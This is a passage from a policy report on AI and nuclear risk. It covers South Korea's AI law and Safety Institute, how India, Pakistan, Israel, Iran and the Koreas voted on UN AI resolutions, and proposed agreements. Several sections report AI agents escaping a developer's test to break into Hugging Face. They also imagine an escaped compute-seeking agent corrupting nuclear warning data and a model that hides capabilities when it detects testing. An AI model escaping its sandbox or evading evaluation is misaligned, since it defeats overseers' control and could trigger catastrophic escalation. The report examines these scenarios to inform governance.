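The maximum fine is 30 million won, about $20,000, and the ministry promised not to impose any fines for at least the first year. A fine that small would hardly affect a large foreign developer, although the company might care about its reputation and access to the South Korean market.

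The Act's most important provision for military purposes exempts AI developed and used only for defence or national security, such as software that helps to decide whether a North Korean launcher is about to fire. The Act does cover software that helps to run a nuclear power station, because the safe operation of nuclear facilities is one of its high-impact categories.

Many countries make similar exceptions, and there are arguments for them. An army can't publish how its warning system works, and a technology ministry has no expertise in missile launches. But an exception doesn't replace the law with another safeguard. The word "only" also makes some systems hard to classify. If the army adapted a commercial language model to summarise intelligence, the company's original model would remain under the Act, but the adapted version might not.

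### The AI Safety Institute

The AI Safety Institute is more direct about loss of control. The science ministry opened it in November 2024, before the Act came into force, to work on three kinds of risk: the technical limits of AI, misuse by people, and loss of control over AI. None of the five governments named loss of control as clearly in their answers to the UN a few months later.

The institute is part of the Electronics and Telecommunications Research Institute, a state laboratory, and works with similar institutes in other countries. It tests models and studies risks, but cannot stop a company from releasing a model. At its opening, its director, Kim Myung-joo, described it as a partner for South Korean companies rather than a regulator. That role may make companies more willing to show it their models, but also less willing to listen to unwelcome findings.

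The break-in at Hugging Face in July 2026 shows a weakness in this arrangement. The Basic Act places its duties on companies that develop AI and provide it to others, so it probably would not cover agents that a foreign company was still testing internally. The institute could study such agents afterwards, but only if the company cooperated.

### A risk for the technology ministry

South Korea's defence specialists have so far left the risk of losing control of AI mostly to these civilian bodies. Lee Sangkyu, Han and Kelly write about Kim's intentions, his commanders and the American alliance. South Korea's intelligence service watches for North Korean hackers who use AI. All of them treat a hostile government as the danger and AI as at most one of its tools. They may discuss loss of control elsewhere, particularly in Korean. Lee Sangkyu was also writing in 2022, before most people had used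 a chatbot.

The division is understandable, since a defence analyst in Seoul lives within range of North Korean artillery and has limited time for a danger that may never arrive. The institute's staff test commercial models and have no reason to know how Kill Chain works. Lee Jae Myung brought the two subjects together when he warned the Security Council that AI might grow into a predator. But he also wants autonomous drones for his army, and has not explained how his warning should affect them.

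Officials could discuss this in the defence and security subcommittee of the National AI Strategy Committee, which Lee Jae Myung set up in 2025 and chairs. The subcommittee's first tasks were to speed up the use of AI in the armed forces. It could also ask the AI Safety Institute to test whether a military system stops when ordered to, which the institute could do without learning any war plans.

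South Korea has a particular reason to take the risk of escaped AI agents seriously. If an agent escaped from a company's test and broke into South Korean military networks, investigators would suspect North Korea first, because its record suggests it is usually responsible for such intrusions.

A runaway AI agent entering North Korea's military networks could be worse. North Korea isolates these networks from the internet, which makes an accidental intrusion unlikely, though OpenAI's sandboxes were also supposed to be isolated. If an agent did get in and disrupted nuclear communications, North Korean officers would probably assume that the United States or South Korea had sent it. Under the 2022 law, North Korea threatens a nuclear strike if an attack by "hostile forces" endangers its command system, and officers who had lost contact with Pyongyang would have no quick way to learn that no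 government had ordered the intrusion.

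## How the states voted and which declarations they signed

On 1 December 2025 the UN General Assembly voted for the first time on a resolution about AI in the systems that command nuclear weapons. It demanded that people stay in control of those systems. The resolution passed easily, but no nuclear-armed state supported it. India and Pakistan abstained, while Israel and North Korea voted against. Where their diplomats explained these votes, the reasons suggest narrower disagreements than a refusal to promise that machines would never fire their missiles.

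### What resolution 80/23 demands

Mexico wrote the draft and began consulting other governments in July 2025. The final text, the UN General Assembly's *Possible risks of the integration of artificial intelligence* (2025), has four operative paragraphs:

1. The Assembly demands human control and oversight of nuclear command, control and communications, including systems that use AI.
2. It urges nuclear-weapon states to publish policies saying that these systems "will not autonomously initiate decisions on the use of nuclear weapons".
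3. It calls for talks on common understandings and confidence-building measures.
4. It puts the subject on the agenda again for autumn 2026.

The resolution is not legally binding, despite the strong word "demands". Mexico assured other delegations that the resolution would create no new process and cost nothing, according to the automatic transcript of the United Nations' *First Committee, 21st plenary meeting* (2025). The First Committee, which handles disarmament, votes on such drafts before the full Assembly does.

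The preamble covers several of the dangers that Pakistan had described to the UN earlier that year, including less time to make decisions, hacking and malfunction. The concern is that these could lead to accidental, unintended or unauthorised use of nuclear weapons. "Malfunction" could be stretched to include a system that resists its operators, but the text does not describe one.

The first paragraph of resolution 80/23 covers much more than the order to launch. A leader who promises to make the final decision in person could still let software judge whether a radar signal is a missile, rank the possible responses and draft the order. Under the resolution, people would have to control and oversee those systems too. The text defines neither control nor oversight, so it is unclear how closely they would have to do this. Switzerland voted in favour but complained that the text did not deal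 with the specifics of human control over nuclear weapons, according to the United Nations' *First Committee, 23rd plenary meeting* (2025).

The General Assembly adopted the resolution by 118 votes to 9, with 44 abstentions. The United Nations' *General Assembly Adopts More Than 60 Resolutions, Decisions of Its First Committee* lists the opponents as Argentina, Burundi, the Central African Republic, France, Israel, North Korea, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States. Iran voted in favour and China abstained. South Korea was not among the nine, so it supported the resolution, abstained or did not vote.

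### Why India and Pakistan abstained

India (2025) told the First Committee that "decisions to use nuclear weapons would be taken by humans". Its written reply on military AI that spring had not mentioned nuclear weapons. India said it abstained because the subject was very complex, states did not share an understanding of the main concepts, and AI could improve nuclear command. It also repeated its view that nobody should stigmatise a whole technology.

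These are all objections to limits on AI. India's promise covers the decision to use nuclear weapons, but the resolution also covers the systems that lead up to that decision, where India apparently wants to keep the option of using AI. Its complaint about undefined concepts is fair. But the resolution addresses this by asking states to work out common understandings, so the complaint is a better reason to join the talks than to stay out.

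The principle that human judgement must stay at the centre of nuclear decisions is hardly in dispute. Ballawar (2026), in *Human Control and India's Nuclear Doctrine in Age of AI*, finds that both the resolution and a statement India made in 2026 at the Conference on Disarmament, the UN's negotiating body in Geneva, rest on this belief.

Pakistan gave two reasons, according to RSIS, a school of international studies in Singapore. It said the resolution left out nuclear risks from AI that arise outside command systems, and ignored differences in how nuclear-armed states manage those systems and how much they disclose about them.

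The first reason is an argument for a broader resolution. The targeting software that worries Pakistan might belong to an Indian satellite intelligence unit or a conventional missile force, outside nuclear command. A rule limited to command systems would then restrict Pakistan's own arrangements but not the Indian AI it fears most. RSIS does not report Pakistan making this argument, but it would explain why Pakistan, which talks so much about AI and nuclear weapons, did not vote for the first UN resolution on them.

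The second reason is that Pakistan, as the weaker side, may gain from keeping India unsure how its nuclear command works. A published policy on AI would remove some of that uncertainty.

### Was disarmament the real objection?

Resolution 80/23 opens by describing the total elimination of nuclear weapons as the only absolute guarantee against their use. Three of its four operative paragraphs apply "pending the total elimination" of the weapons. A government that wants to keep its arsenal might reject this language without caring much about AI.

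That probably does not explain why India and Pakistan abstained. On disarmament, the resolution relies on the final document of a 1978 special session of the General Assembly. Both countries cited that session with approval in the same round of committee meetings. They object to pressure to join the Non-Proliferation Treaty, which the resolution does not name.

A state that dislikes one paragraph of a resolution can ask the committee for a separate vote on it. The United Nations' *List of proposals contained in the report of the First Committee* (2025) shows India, Pakistan, Israel and North Korea using this option together against two paragraphs of a resolution on nuclear proliferation in the Middle East. Pakistan explained that it could not accept the paragraphs' references to universal membership of the treaty.

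Reaching Critical Will's *Draft Resolutions, Voting Results, and Explanations of Vote from First Committee 2025* (2025) records only two separate votes on parts of the resolution on AI in nuclear command. The first was on the paragraph describing AI's technical weaknesses, which the Assembly passed by 104 to 7 with 47 abstentions, 14 fewer votes in favour than the whole resolution received. The second was on returning to the subject in 2026. There was no separate vote on the disarmament language. States that opposed the entire text had little reason to ask for one, but the pattern suggests that many of the other states' doubts were about AI.

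Mexico had also softened the draft to attract nuclear-armed states. Egypt voted for the draft but regretted that it had lost much of its ambition on disarmament, and complained that the nuclear-armed states still did not support it.

Australia, which supported the resolution, and Japan, which abstained, wanted more attention to AI's benefits. France, Britain and the United States objected on similar grounds, and RSIS reports that China's reasoning was close to theirs. Russia instead thought the subject was premature and wanted states with nuclear weapons to discuss it among themselves first.

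### Iran's support, and two votes without explanation

Iran praised Mexico's initiative and said that nobody must ever delegate nuclear decisions to autonomous systems. It added that reducing risk could not replace disarmament and accused certain states of putting technological advantage before collective security.

This was the clearest commitment to human control from any of the six countries, but it also restricted its own government the least. Iran had no nuclear weapons and so no nuclear command to restrict, whereas its enemies had both. The statement would be more credible if Iran repeated it after building a weapon.

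Reaching Critical Will lists no explanation from North Korea or Israel for their votes on nuclear command. The lack of an explanation is weak evidence about their views, because delegations had only five minutes before the voting to explain all their votes on nuclear drafts, and most had older disputes to raise. Israel used its time to discuss the Middle East and the treaty banning nuclear weapons.

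Disarmament language is a likely reason for North Korea's vote. Its delegate told the committee, in a speech about other drafts, that the country's status as a nuclear-weapon state was "irreversible forever" and that no committee resolution should question its right to the weapons. A text that treats all arsenals as temporary would be hard for that government to support. AI may have mattered too. The country's 2022 law threatens automatic retaliation, and a published promise that no machine could start a strike might weaken that threat, even if people would in fact carry out the retaliation.

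Nuclear ambiguity does not fully explain Israel's opposition. More than 100 countries without nuclear weapons voted in favour, so Israel could have done the same without admitting that it has them. It could also have abstained. Its votes on military AI in general are a better clue to its reasons.

### Why Israel turned against the military AI resolution

On the same day, the Assembly adopted resolution 80/58 on military AI, the successor to the 2024 resolution that asked governments for their views. The vote was 167 to 5, with 5 abstentions. Israel, North Korea, Burundi, Russia and the United States voted against it, and Iran abstained. South Korea and the Netherlands again led the work on the resolution, which convened the June 2026 meeting in Geneva.

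Israel had voted for the 2024 version. It was one of four states that requested votes on the new one, along with the United States, Russia and Iran. Reaching Critical Will lists no Israeli explanation for the change in position.

One possible explanation is that Israel followed the United States, which had also supported the earlier text. *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI* (Klare, 2025) reports that the American delegation now warned of a "global governance regime" that would put a critical technology under central control. Israel voted with the United States on nuclear command, military AI and autonomous weapons. But in the same session the two split on a resolution about the treaty banning nuclear tests, with Israel in favor and the United States against.

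The other explanation is that the resolution had changed. In 2024 the Assembly mostly wanted written opinions from governments, but in 2025 it wanted them to meet and discuss proposed rules and next steps. Israel had already told the UN that it preferred an incremental approach and favoured a declaration led by the United States.

The paragraph votes fit this second reason fairly well. The Assembly voted separately on 14 paragraphs of resolution 80/58. Three had no opponents, while the last four operative paragraphs each had three or four. In UN resolutions, paragraphs near the end usually arrange meetings, reports and future agenda items. The published totals don't name the opponents, so Israel may not have been among them, but they seem to have objected mainly to the follow-up arrangements. American influence and dislike of a UN process could easily both have played a part, since the United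 States also objected to where the process might lead.

Like Israel, Iran withheld its support, but it probably abstained for nearly the opposite reason. Israel seems to have feared that the talks would produce rules, while Iran had complained in its written reply that the existing approach was too weak and too political.

India voted in favour but abstained on two paragraphs because it does not accept that human rights law creates obligations in armed conflict, including when armies use AI. It accepts only the laws of war as binding there. The distinction could matter for a system like Lavender, because human rights law generally sets stricter limits on when a state may kill a suspect.

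### Autonomous weapons, in 2025 and 2026

The third vote was on a text about lethal autonomous weapons. It encouraged states to finish drafting the elements of a possible agreement, with a view to later negotiations. The Assembly adopted it by 164 votes to 6, with 7 abstentions. Israel and North Korea again voted against, and Iran again abstained.

India supported it but insisted that the talks belong in the existing expert group on certain conventional weapons. That group works by consensus and has not decided whether an agreement would be binding. India can therefore support the talks without committing to a treaty, and it could block a result it disliked.

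Pakistan is not listed as opposing or abstaining on either the military AI resolution or the autonomous weapons resolution, so it voted for both unless its delegate was absent. A vote for the autonomous weapons resolution would match its call for a ban on weapons without human control.

In autumn 2026, 163 states supported a new resolution on autonomous weapons, according to Stop Killer Robots' *163 states support UNGA resolution on autonomous weapons*. Support remained about as broad as before, although the total does not show whether Israel, Iran or North Korea had changed position. As resolution 80/23 required, the same session's agenda included AI in nuclear command. This was the first chance for India and Pakistan to reconsider after the break-in at Hugging Face.

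### South Korea's summits

South Korea has done more than any other country in this group to build a forum on military AI. It co-hosted the first summit on Responsible AI in the Military Domain with the Netherlands in The Hague in 2023, hosted the second in Seoul in September 2024, and took part in the third in A Coruña, Spain, in February 2026. Governments that attend can endorse a non-binding declaration.

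About 60 countries endorsed the Seoul declaration, the *Blueprint for Action*. It included a commitment to keep human control over every action critical to informing and executing decisions on nuclear use. India and Israel did not endorse it.

They are also not among the 45 countries listed for the *A Coruña Declaration* (2026) from Spain's Foreign Ministry. The list includes South Korea and Pakistan but not Iran, North Korea, the United States, China or Russia.

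Pakistan is the only one of the four nuclear-armed states that endorsed the latest declaration. It shares India's complaint about competing processes but signed anyway, so that complaint cannot fully explain India's absence. Endorsing the declaration also helps Pakistan present itself as the more responsible neighbour, and it gives up little by doing so. This does not make its position insincere, because it has consistently emphasised human control. However, the declaration gives India no new way to check whether Pakistan follows it.

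France and Britain are also on Spain's list of states that endorsed the A Coruña declaration, two months after they voted against resolution 80/23. Both have long promised human control over nuclear decisions, and the resolution quotes that promise. They evidently objected to the UN's text, or to the UN's role in demanding human control, rather than to the principle itself.

### Declarations about civilian AI

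India hosted a summit in New Delhi the same month and promoted the resulting declaration. The text is voluntary and mostly about access to AI, economic development and public benefit. A government could endorse all of this without taking a position on runaway AI or nuclear command, so its support for the Delhi declaration is weak evidence of its views on either.

The Paris Call for AI Safety and Security, of November 2026, is more relevant to runaway AI because its signatories promise outside testing and shared alerts about serious incidents. But only six countries, including France and Canada, signed it at first, so we can infer very little about a government that didn't.

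The UN's Second Committee, which deals with economic questions, voted later that month on a Russian draft about the governance of civilian AI. EconoTimes' *UN committee approves AI governance draft after divided vote* (2026) gives the result as 79 to 57, with 47 abstentions. The draft would affirm the UN's role in discussions of AI for development. The European Union thought it prejudged a separate UN process, and Canada said its objections were mainly procedural.

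North Korea was one of the draft's sponsors, according to the Russian newspaper Kommersant, although the text calls for protecting human rights throughout the life of an AI system. The draft excludes military uses of AI, so it would not restrict North Korean drones or nuclear command. Sponsoring it also helped Russia, which North Korea had joined in opposing all three resolutions in 2025. It is unclear how the other five countries voted. The full Assembly is due to consider the draft in December 2026.

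### The positions side by side

| Country | AI in nuclear command (80/23) | Military AI (80/58) | Autonomous weapons (2025) | Declarations and other texts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| India | Abstained | For | For | Hosted the Delhi summit and backed its declaration; did not endorse Seoul or A Coruña |
| Pakistan | Abstained | For, unless absent | For, unless absent | Endorsed A Coruña |
| Israel | Against | Against | Against | Did not endorse Seoul or A Coruña |
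| Iran | For | Abstained | Abstained | Did not endorse A Coruña |
| North Korea | Against | Against | Against | Did not endorse A Coruña; sponsored the Russian draft on civilian AI |
| South Korea | Not against | For; led the work | For, unless absent | Hosted Seoul; endorsed A Coruña |

India and Israel had each told the UN, in almost the same words, that AI should not be stigmatised, but they voted differently on all three resolutions. Their votes seem to reflect their views of the UN more than their views of AI. India will join UN talks as long as it can shape or block the outcome, while Israel now opposes even resolutions that would only continue the discussion.

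Israel and North Korea voted the same way on all three resolutions, although their interests have almost nothing in common. Israel voted each time with its main ally, the United States, and North Korea voted with its main ally, Russia. The United States and Russia were on the same side in all three votes, for different reasons.

### What a vote says about fear

Pakistan has described the danger of AI and nuclear weapons in more detail than the other countries, yet it abstained on the vote in the first column. That column therefore doesn't reliably show how much each country worries about the danger. Going by those votes alone, Iran would be the most worried, Pakistan no more worried than India, and Israel not worried at all.

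A government's vote reflects its view of the wording, the forum, the sponsors and the likely next steps, as well as its view of the danger. The United States switched from yes to no on military AI within a year, and it explained the change in terms of global governance, not a smaller danger. Votes also depend on what a government would have to give up. Iran could support limits on nuclear command without giving up anything, while India would have been accepting limits on its own forces.

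Votes are better evidence of what a government is willing to accept in public. India and Pakistan did not join the nine opponents, so they can support a revised text without reversing themselves. Judging by its explanation, India might be persuaded by agreed definitions and some recognition that AI can improve nuclear command. Pakistan would apparently want the text to cover AI used to find and attack nuclear forces. India might strongly resist that, because it could restrict conventional systems that India also needs against China. ORF likewise expects rivalry and uneven commitments to limit what the resolution can achieve.

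None of these votes shows whether a government fears losing control of AI, because no resolution addressed that risk directly. The demand for human control in resolution 80/23 concerns delegation more than loss of control, since a government can promise to keep control without knowing how.

The UN handles military and civilian AI in separate committees, so risks that cross from one to the other are easy to miss. The First Committee's resolutions cover military AI, and the Second Committee's draft excludes military uses. One such risk would be an AI agent that escaped from a company's test and entered a nuclear-armed state's military network.

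## Agreements that have been proposed, and who could accept them

No nuclear-armed state supported resolution 80/23, which demanded human control over nuclear command. Smaller or more specific agreements might avoid some of these states' objections. Most proposals from diplomats and experts concern nuclear crises, but a few would also cover AI systems that escape human control.

The table estimates how the six countries would respond. The estimates come from past statements, votes and interests, because the governments have not formally answered most of these proposals.

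| Proposal | What a state would have to do | Main threat model | More likely to accept | More likely to refuse |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human-control pledge | Promise that people will decide on any use of nuclear weapons | Delegation of force decisions | India, Pakistan, Iran, South Korea | Israel, North Korea |
| Limits on AI for pre-emptive strikes | Restrict software that finds and targets nuclear forces | Faster escalation | Pakistan, Iran, perhaps North Korea | India, Israel, South Korea |
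| No cyberattacks on nuclear command | Keep its hackers out of a rival's NC3 | Faster escalation | India and Pakistan, with each other | Israel, North Korea, perhaps South Korea |
| Hotline for AI incidents | Answer a rival's questions quickly and truthfully | Faster escalation, perhaps loss of control | India, Pakistan, South Korea | North Korea; Israel and Iran with each other |
| International AI task force | Adopt common rules and let foreign experts evaluate how it applies them | Misuse and loss of control | India, South Korea | Iran, North Korea, perhaps Pakistan |
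| "Red lines" | Ban certain kinds of AI system | Loss of control, among others | Pakistan, perhaps India and South Korea | Israel, North Korea |

### One sentence from Lima

The main precedent for a nuclear pledge is a single sentence from Joe Biden and Xi Jinping's meeting in Lima on 16 November 2024. The two leaders "affirmed the need to maintain human control over the decision to ...", according to the White House's *Readout of President Joe Biden's Meeting with President Xi Jinping* (2024). The Pakistani newspaper Dawn reports that China's official summary made the same point. In the White House's *On-the-Record Press Gaggle by APNSA Jake Sullivan* (2024), Biden's national security adviser calls it the first such statement by the two countries and a step forward on "AI safety and risk".

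The promise is easy to keep because it covers only the decision, so both countries can still use AI in the steps before it. The readout does not define "control" or mention any way to verify it.

Donald Trump and Xi went further in one respect when they met in Shenzhen in November 2026. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said they agreed that no major military operation should begin without "a human being involved" (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). This covers conventional war too, but involvement is a lower standard than control, and an officer who spends 20 seconds approving a name from Lavender would meet it. Neither government has explained how the agreement will work (Udinmwen, *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, 2026).

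India and Pakistan could adopt the Lima sentence on human control of nuclear weapons now. To comply, they would have to make sure that no software could order or carry out a launch by itself. Outsiders could not check this directly. Satellites can be used to count launchers, but removing a person from a launch procedure might require only a software change, and no nuclear-armed state would show that software to a rival. The two governments could exchange descriptions of their procedures, but this would help only if each believed the other.

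Leaders might keep the pledge anyway, because they seldom want to give up the power to decide. That reluctance is weaker in a leader who expects an enemy to kill him at the start of a war and distrusts his own officers. Kim Jong Un fits this description, so his pledge would matter most and be the hardest to believe.

A seminar paper described in the Belfer Center's *Strategic Assurance Dilemma* argues that AI gives India and Pakistan more information about what the other's forces can do but leaves them less sure of the other's intentions, so restraint can look like preparation for an attack. Better surveillance might also reassure each country, for example by showing that its rival's launchers have stayed in their garages, but it could not confirm that the rival had kept a promise about software.

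### The Istanbul dialogue

Indian and Pakistani experts discussed a pledge of this kind in Istanbul in February 2025, at the second of BASIC's unofficial dialogues. Repussard and colleagues published an account of it by two Indians and two Pakistanis. One of the four writers, Adil Sultan, had spent more than 14 years at the Strategic Plans Division, which manages Pakistan's nuclear arsenal.

The participants agreed that humans must stay in the loop in nuclear command, but differed on whether India and Pakistan could promise this unilaterally. Some considered such a promise politically unworkable unless the five recognised nuclear powers (the United States, Russia, China, France and Britain) moved first.

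That condition was close to being met. The United States, Britain and France had promised in 2022 to keep humans in control of nuclear weapons, and China made a similar commitment with the United States in Lima, which left only Russia. Pakistan declared its support for the principle in spring 2025. Later that year India told the UN, without waiting for Russia, that people would take decisions on nuclear use. India and Pakistan still have no shared text, but they could write one without settling anything else between them.

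Participants also suggested that the five powers admit India and Pakistan to their talks on nuclear risk, where all seven could repeat the Lima sentence. Both countries would probably welcome the recognition. But the four authors doubted that the five would lead, because their Western and non-Western members distrust each other. The arrangement would also leave out Israel and North Korea.

The experts in Istanbul recognised that a declaration like the one in Lima would not remove the danger that decision-support systems could mislead the people who decide.

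### Pakistan's three measures

Pakistan wants negotiations at the Conference on Disarmament in Geneva, where it proposed a new agenda item on military AI in 2023. Its written reply to the UN lists three measures that a special group there could work on:

1. States would commit to keeping human control over decisions to use nuclear weapons, without replacing human judgement.
2. They would ban the use of AI to manipulate data or target NC3.
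3. They would restrain the deployment and use of AI that could initiate pre-emptive strikes and add to the risk of nuclear escalation.

The commitment to human judgement is slightly stronger than the Lima sentence, because an officer who approves whatever the software recommends has arguably let it replace his judgement. The ban on attacking NC3 oddly covers only attacks that use AI. An attack with ordinary hacking tools would be just as dangerous, and investigators might not be able to tell whether AI had been used.

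Limits on using AI for pre-emptive strikes would address Pakistan's main fear, but they are the hardest to define. The software that finds a missile launcher in a satellite image can also find a tank or a flooded village. To prove compliance, a government would have to reveal what its intelligence services look for. India would probably refuse because it needs such software against China, and South Korea would probably refuse because its Kill Chain strike plan depends on it. North Korea might welcome a limit on Kill Chain, but it would be unlikely to let anyone inspect its own forces.

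All six countries belong to the Conference, which works by consensus, so any of them can block its work. Pakistan argues that the consensus rule protects every state's vital interests. India blocked the nuclear test ban treaty there in 1996, and Pakistan has for years held up talks on ending production of fissile material for weapons. Pakistan would have a better chance of getting the human-control commitment if it did not tie that commitment to restraints that India will not accept.

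### Adding cyberattacks to the 1988 agreement

India and Pakistan already have a working nuclear agreement. In December 1988 they promised not to attack each other's nuclear installations, and every January they exchange lists of these sites. The January 2025 exchange was the 34th in a row, so even the Kargil war of 1999 did not interrupt the practice.

Some participants in Istanbul wanted to extend the agreement to cyberattacks on NC3 and the satellites that serve it. Others thought this would be exceptionally difficult in the current political climate. Another suggestion was to protect data centres of national importance.

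Under the 1988 agreement, India and Pakistan exchange lists of their nuclear sites. This method would be hard to apply to the networks that carry nuclear orders. A list of reactors reveals little, because a rival can see most of them from space, but a list of networks would help hackers find targets. The two governments could instead ban attacks on nuclear command networks without listing them. Each would then have to guess which of the other's networks the ban covered, since the same cables and satellites may also serve conventional forces.

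Compliance would also be harder to check, because an intrusion may stay hidden for months, while everyone would notice a bombed reactor. Spies and saboteurs also break into networks by similar means. Repussard and colleagues write that even with an agreement, decision-makers would worry about whether they could rely on it in an intense crisis.

A ban could still be useful if it made each government check with the other before retaliating. The text could require the two governments to consult about any intrusion into nuclear command systems, including one by an AI agent that no government had sent.

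### Hotlines and Sahar Khan's small measures

The United States and China have set a precedent for consultation about AI. They agreed in May 2026 to hold government talks on it, according to Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026). CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) reports that in September they added a channel for AI incidents and promised faster work on military crisis communications.

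The U.S. and Chinese passages quoted in *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) are nearly identical, except that the White House uses "SI", for "super intelligence", Trump's preferred name for AI. Neither passage defines "incident", which could mean a runaway agent, a cyberattack or a drone that crossed a border.

Participants in Istanbul suggested that India and Pakistan use the existing hotline between their directors of military operations to discuss AI, or create a separate "cyber-nuclear" line to clarify threats in real time. Each government would have to staff the line with people who understand networks and let them answer candidly. It would be much harder for a caller to check that the answers are true than to check that the line is staffed.

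An honest answer might not help much either. If an escaped agent entered an Indian military network, a Pakistani officer could truthfully deny responsibility but would have no proof. The proof would be in the records of the agent's developer, a company in California, which might need days to find it. OpenAI took four days to trace the Hugging Face intrusion to its own agents. A useful hotline for AI incidents therefore needs a link to the developers. In September, OpenAI called for secure channels between governments and operators of critical infrastructure, according to ABC News' *Is the world safer from AI risk after the Trump-Xi summit?* (2026).

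For the other two pairs of states, even direct communication is difficult. North Korea stopped answering South Korea's calls on the inter-Korean hotlines in April 2023, and Israel and Iran would need a third country to pass messages between them.

Sahar Khan, an independent analyst, argues in APLN's *AI is Quietly Reshaping Nuclear Risk in South Asia* that India and Pakistan can reduce the risk from AI through modest steps, without a broad arms control treaty. They could do so without first settling their disagreement over autonomous weapons, on which Pakistan wants binding rules and India prefers flexible norms.

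She is mainly concerned with conventional forces. In one of her examples, a commander attributes a drone to the wrong country, automated air defences respond, and the fighting grows beyond what anyone intended. She proposes a public pledge on launch authority, a dedicated channel for drone incidents, and an informal understanding not to hack infrastructure close to nuclear command. She also wants each military to adopt a "pause-and-verify" rule, which would require a second confirmation before automated air defences widen their target list during an ambiguous alert.

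Unlike the other proposals, the pause rule benefits a country that adopts it even if its rival cheats. During a clash with Pakistan in February 2019, Indian air defences shot down one of India's own helicopters, killing everyone on board. A second check might prevent such a mistake, whether a person or a program makes the first identification. But the pause takes seconds, and commanders under real attack might switch it off. Neither country could tell whether the other had done so.

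### A task force like the one for money laundering

None of these measures would stop an AI system from escaping in the first place. Vivek Chadha's brief for IDSA, which treats future AGI as a weapon its owners may be unable to recall, proposes an international body modelled on the Financial Action Task Force (FATF). His biography in MP-IDSA's *Impact of AI on Money Laundering and Terrorist Financing* (2026) lists a book on countering terrorist finance, which is part of the FATF's work.

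The FATF, which the G7 countries founded in 1989, works by peer pressure. It sets standards, and each country turns them into laws that make banks identify their customers, keep records and report suspicious payments to a national financial intelligence unit. Foreign experts then visit to check how well the system works in practice. Countries with serious weaknesses go on a public "grey list", and the worst cases on a blacklist. The FATF cannot fine anyone, but banks elsewhere become wary of a listed country, which makes its trade and borrowing more expensive.

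Pakistan was on the Financial Action Task Force (FATF) grey list from 2018 to 2022 and tightened its laws to get off it, which shows that listing can change a government's behaviour. But Pakistan accused India of using the FATF against it, so it might distrust a similar system for AI led by India. Iran and North Korea have spent years on the FATF blacklist and would expect the same treatment under an AI version.

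The model's reporting system would suit AI well. Banks report suspicious payments to national units, which the Egmont Group connects. AI developers could tell national agencies, such as India's CERT-In, when agents exceed their instructions, and the agencies could then warn one another. CERT-In's warning in October 2026 depended on what developers chose to disclose.

The rest of the analogy is weaker. The FATF has influence because most countries need access to a financial system that its richest members dominate. An AI task force would have to pressure the United States and China, where the leading developers are, and those two countries need other governments' approval much less. India could threaten to close its large market, but it also wants guaranteed access to American models.

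Money is also easier to track than AI models. Most large payments pass through a bank that keeps records, whereas a company can test a dangerous model on its own computers before it has any customers, and people can copy an open model without any transaction to report. Records of advanced chip sales are more like bank records, but they show only who has computing power, not how they use it.

A deeper difference is that banks know how to check a customer's identity, while nobody yet knows how to ensure that a very capable model will stay under control. Foreign evaluators could check whether a developer monitors its agents and isolates its tests, but could not certify that the model was safe. Chadha concedes that AI is too decentralised for a single regulator, and sees the task force more as a platform for joint initiatives and expert warnings. The FATF already studies AI, but its *Artificial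 Intelligence and Deepfakes* covers how AI affects money laundering and the financing of terrorism and weapons proliferation.

Participants in Istanbul considered a stricter model, in which a committee would oversee companies and individuals who develop new technologies. It would resemble the committee that monitors how governments carry out Security Council resolution 1540, of 2004, which legally obliges every state to keep weapons of mass destruction out of the hands of non-state actors. Unlike a pledge between governments, the new committee would cover companies. The Indian and Pakistani participants did not agree on whether such a committee was feasible.

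### Red lines

The Global Call for AI Red Lines, which *India's AI Gambit* cited, asked governments in September 2025 to agree by the end of 2026 on things AI must never do or be used for. Its examples cover both delegation, such as handing nuclear launch authority to AI, and loss of control, such as building systems that copy themselves without permission or that nobody can switch off.

By early December 2026 governments had reached no such agreement, although support had grown. The UN human rights chief, Volker Türk, backed the idea in September (Stanciuc, 2026, *UN rights chief calls for international red lines on AI*). In AI Safety Connect's *Statement on RSI 2026* (2026), three civil society groups urged governments to limit recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help to build more capable successors. Xinhua's *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide*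 (2026) reports that there were calls at a November summit in Barbados for an international initiative to keep frontier models under human control, and that the UN Secretary-General asked for a global risk framework within a year.

Much depends on whether governments restrict conduct that inspectors can check. "No company may run agents of this capability without outside monitoring" does so, whereas "No AI may escape human control" expresses a hope, because a developer may break the rule by accident. A ban on systems able to copy themselves would be only partly checkable, since inspectors could test for the ability but a model that detected the test might not display it.

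Five of the six countries would give up little at first under a ban on the most dangerous frontier systems, since those systems come from elsewhere. The exception, South Korea, has a larger AI industry to protect and has called binding rules on military AI premature. India's position is less predictable. It objects to rules on the technology itself, as opposed to its uses, but *India's AI Gambit* argued for keeping uncontrollable models out of the country entirely. Iran favors binding law, but Ali Khamenei warned of an AI equivalent of the International Atomic Energy Agency, and strict red lines would probably require such an agency.

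The largest obstacle is US opposition. Trump told the General Assembly in September that his government would oppose any "globalist scheme" for controlling AI, according to Global Times' *World leaders call for stronger AI safeguards at UN General Assembly* (2026). Israel would probably follow the United States. An agreement signed only by the six countries in this report would not bind laboratories in San Francisco.

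### An escaped agent in a nuclear crisis

How much would a nuclear pledge help with loss of control? Suppose India and Pakistan have both promised to keep humans in control of their nuclear weapons. An American company then loses track of an AI agent during a test, as OpenAI did in July 2026. During a tense week, the agent breaks into a network that carries warning data to Indian commanders. The agent is seeking computing power and has no instructions about missiles.

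| What happens | Does the pledge help? | What would help more |
|---|---|---|
| The agent escapes from the test | No, it binds two governments and not a foreign company | Better isolation and monitoring by the developer |
| It enters the Indian network | No | Better cybersecurity |
| It interferes with the system that carries launch orders | Yes, if a launch still requires a person to act | Keeping warheads apart from their launchers |
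| It corrupts the warning data, and officers think they see an attack | Very little, because a person still decides | Independent sensors and more time to check |
| India blames Pakistan for the intrusion | No | A hotline, and a prompt warning from the developer |

The pledge would prevent one possible cause of disaster, an unauthorised launch by a machine, but both countries probably prevent that already. It would not make the escape less likely or protect an officer who makes a free and careful decision based on false information.

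A broader promise would help somewhat more. The declaration from the 2024 summit in Seoul calls for human control over actions critical to "informing" nuclear decisions as well as executing them. If India and Pakistan took this to mean that people must check a warning against a source the software cannot alter, it would help with the corrupted data. The remaining risk would lie with the developer, which neither government regulates.

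### Useful habits or a diversion?

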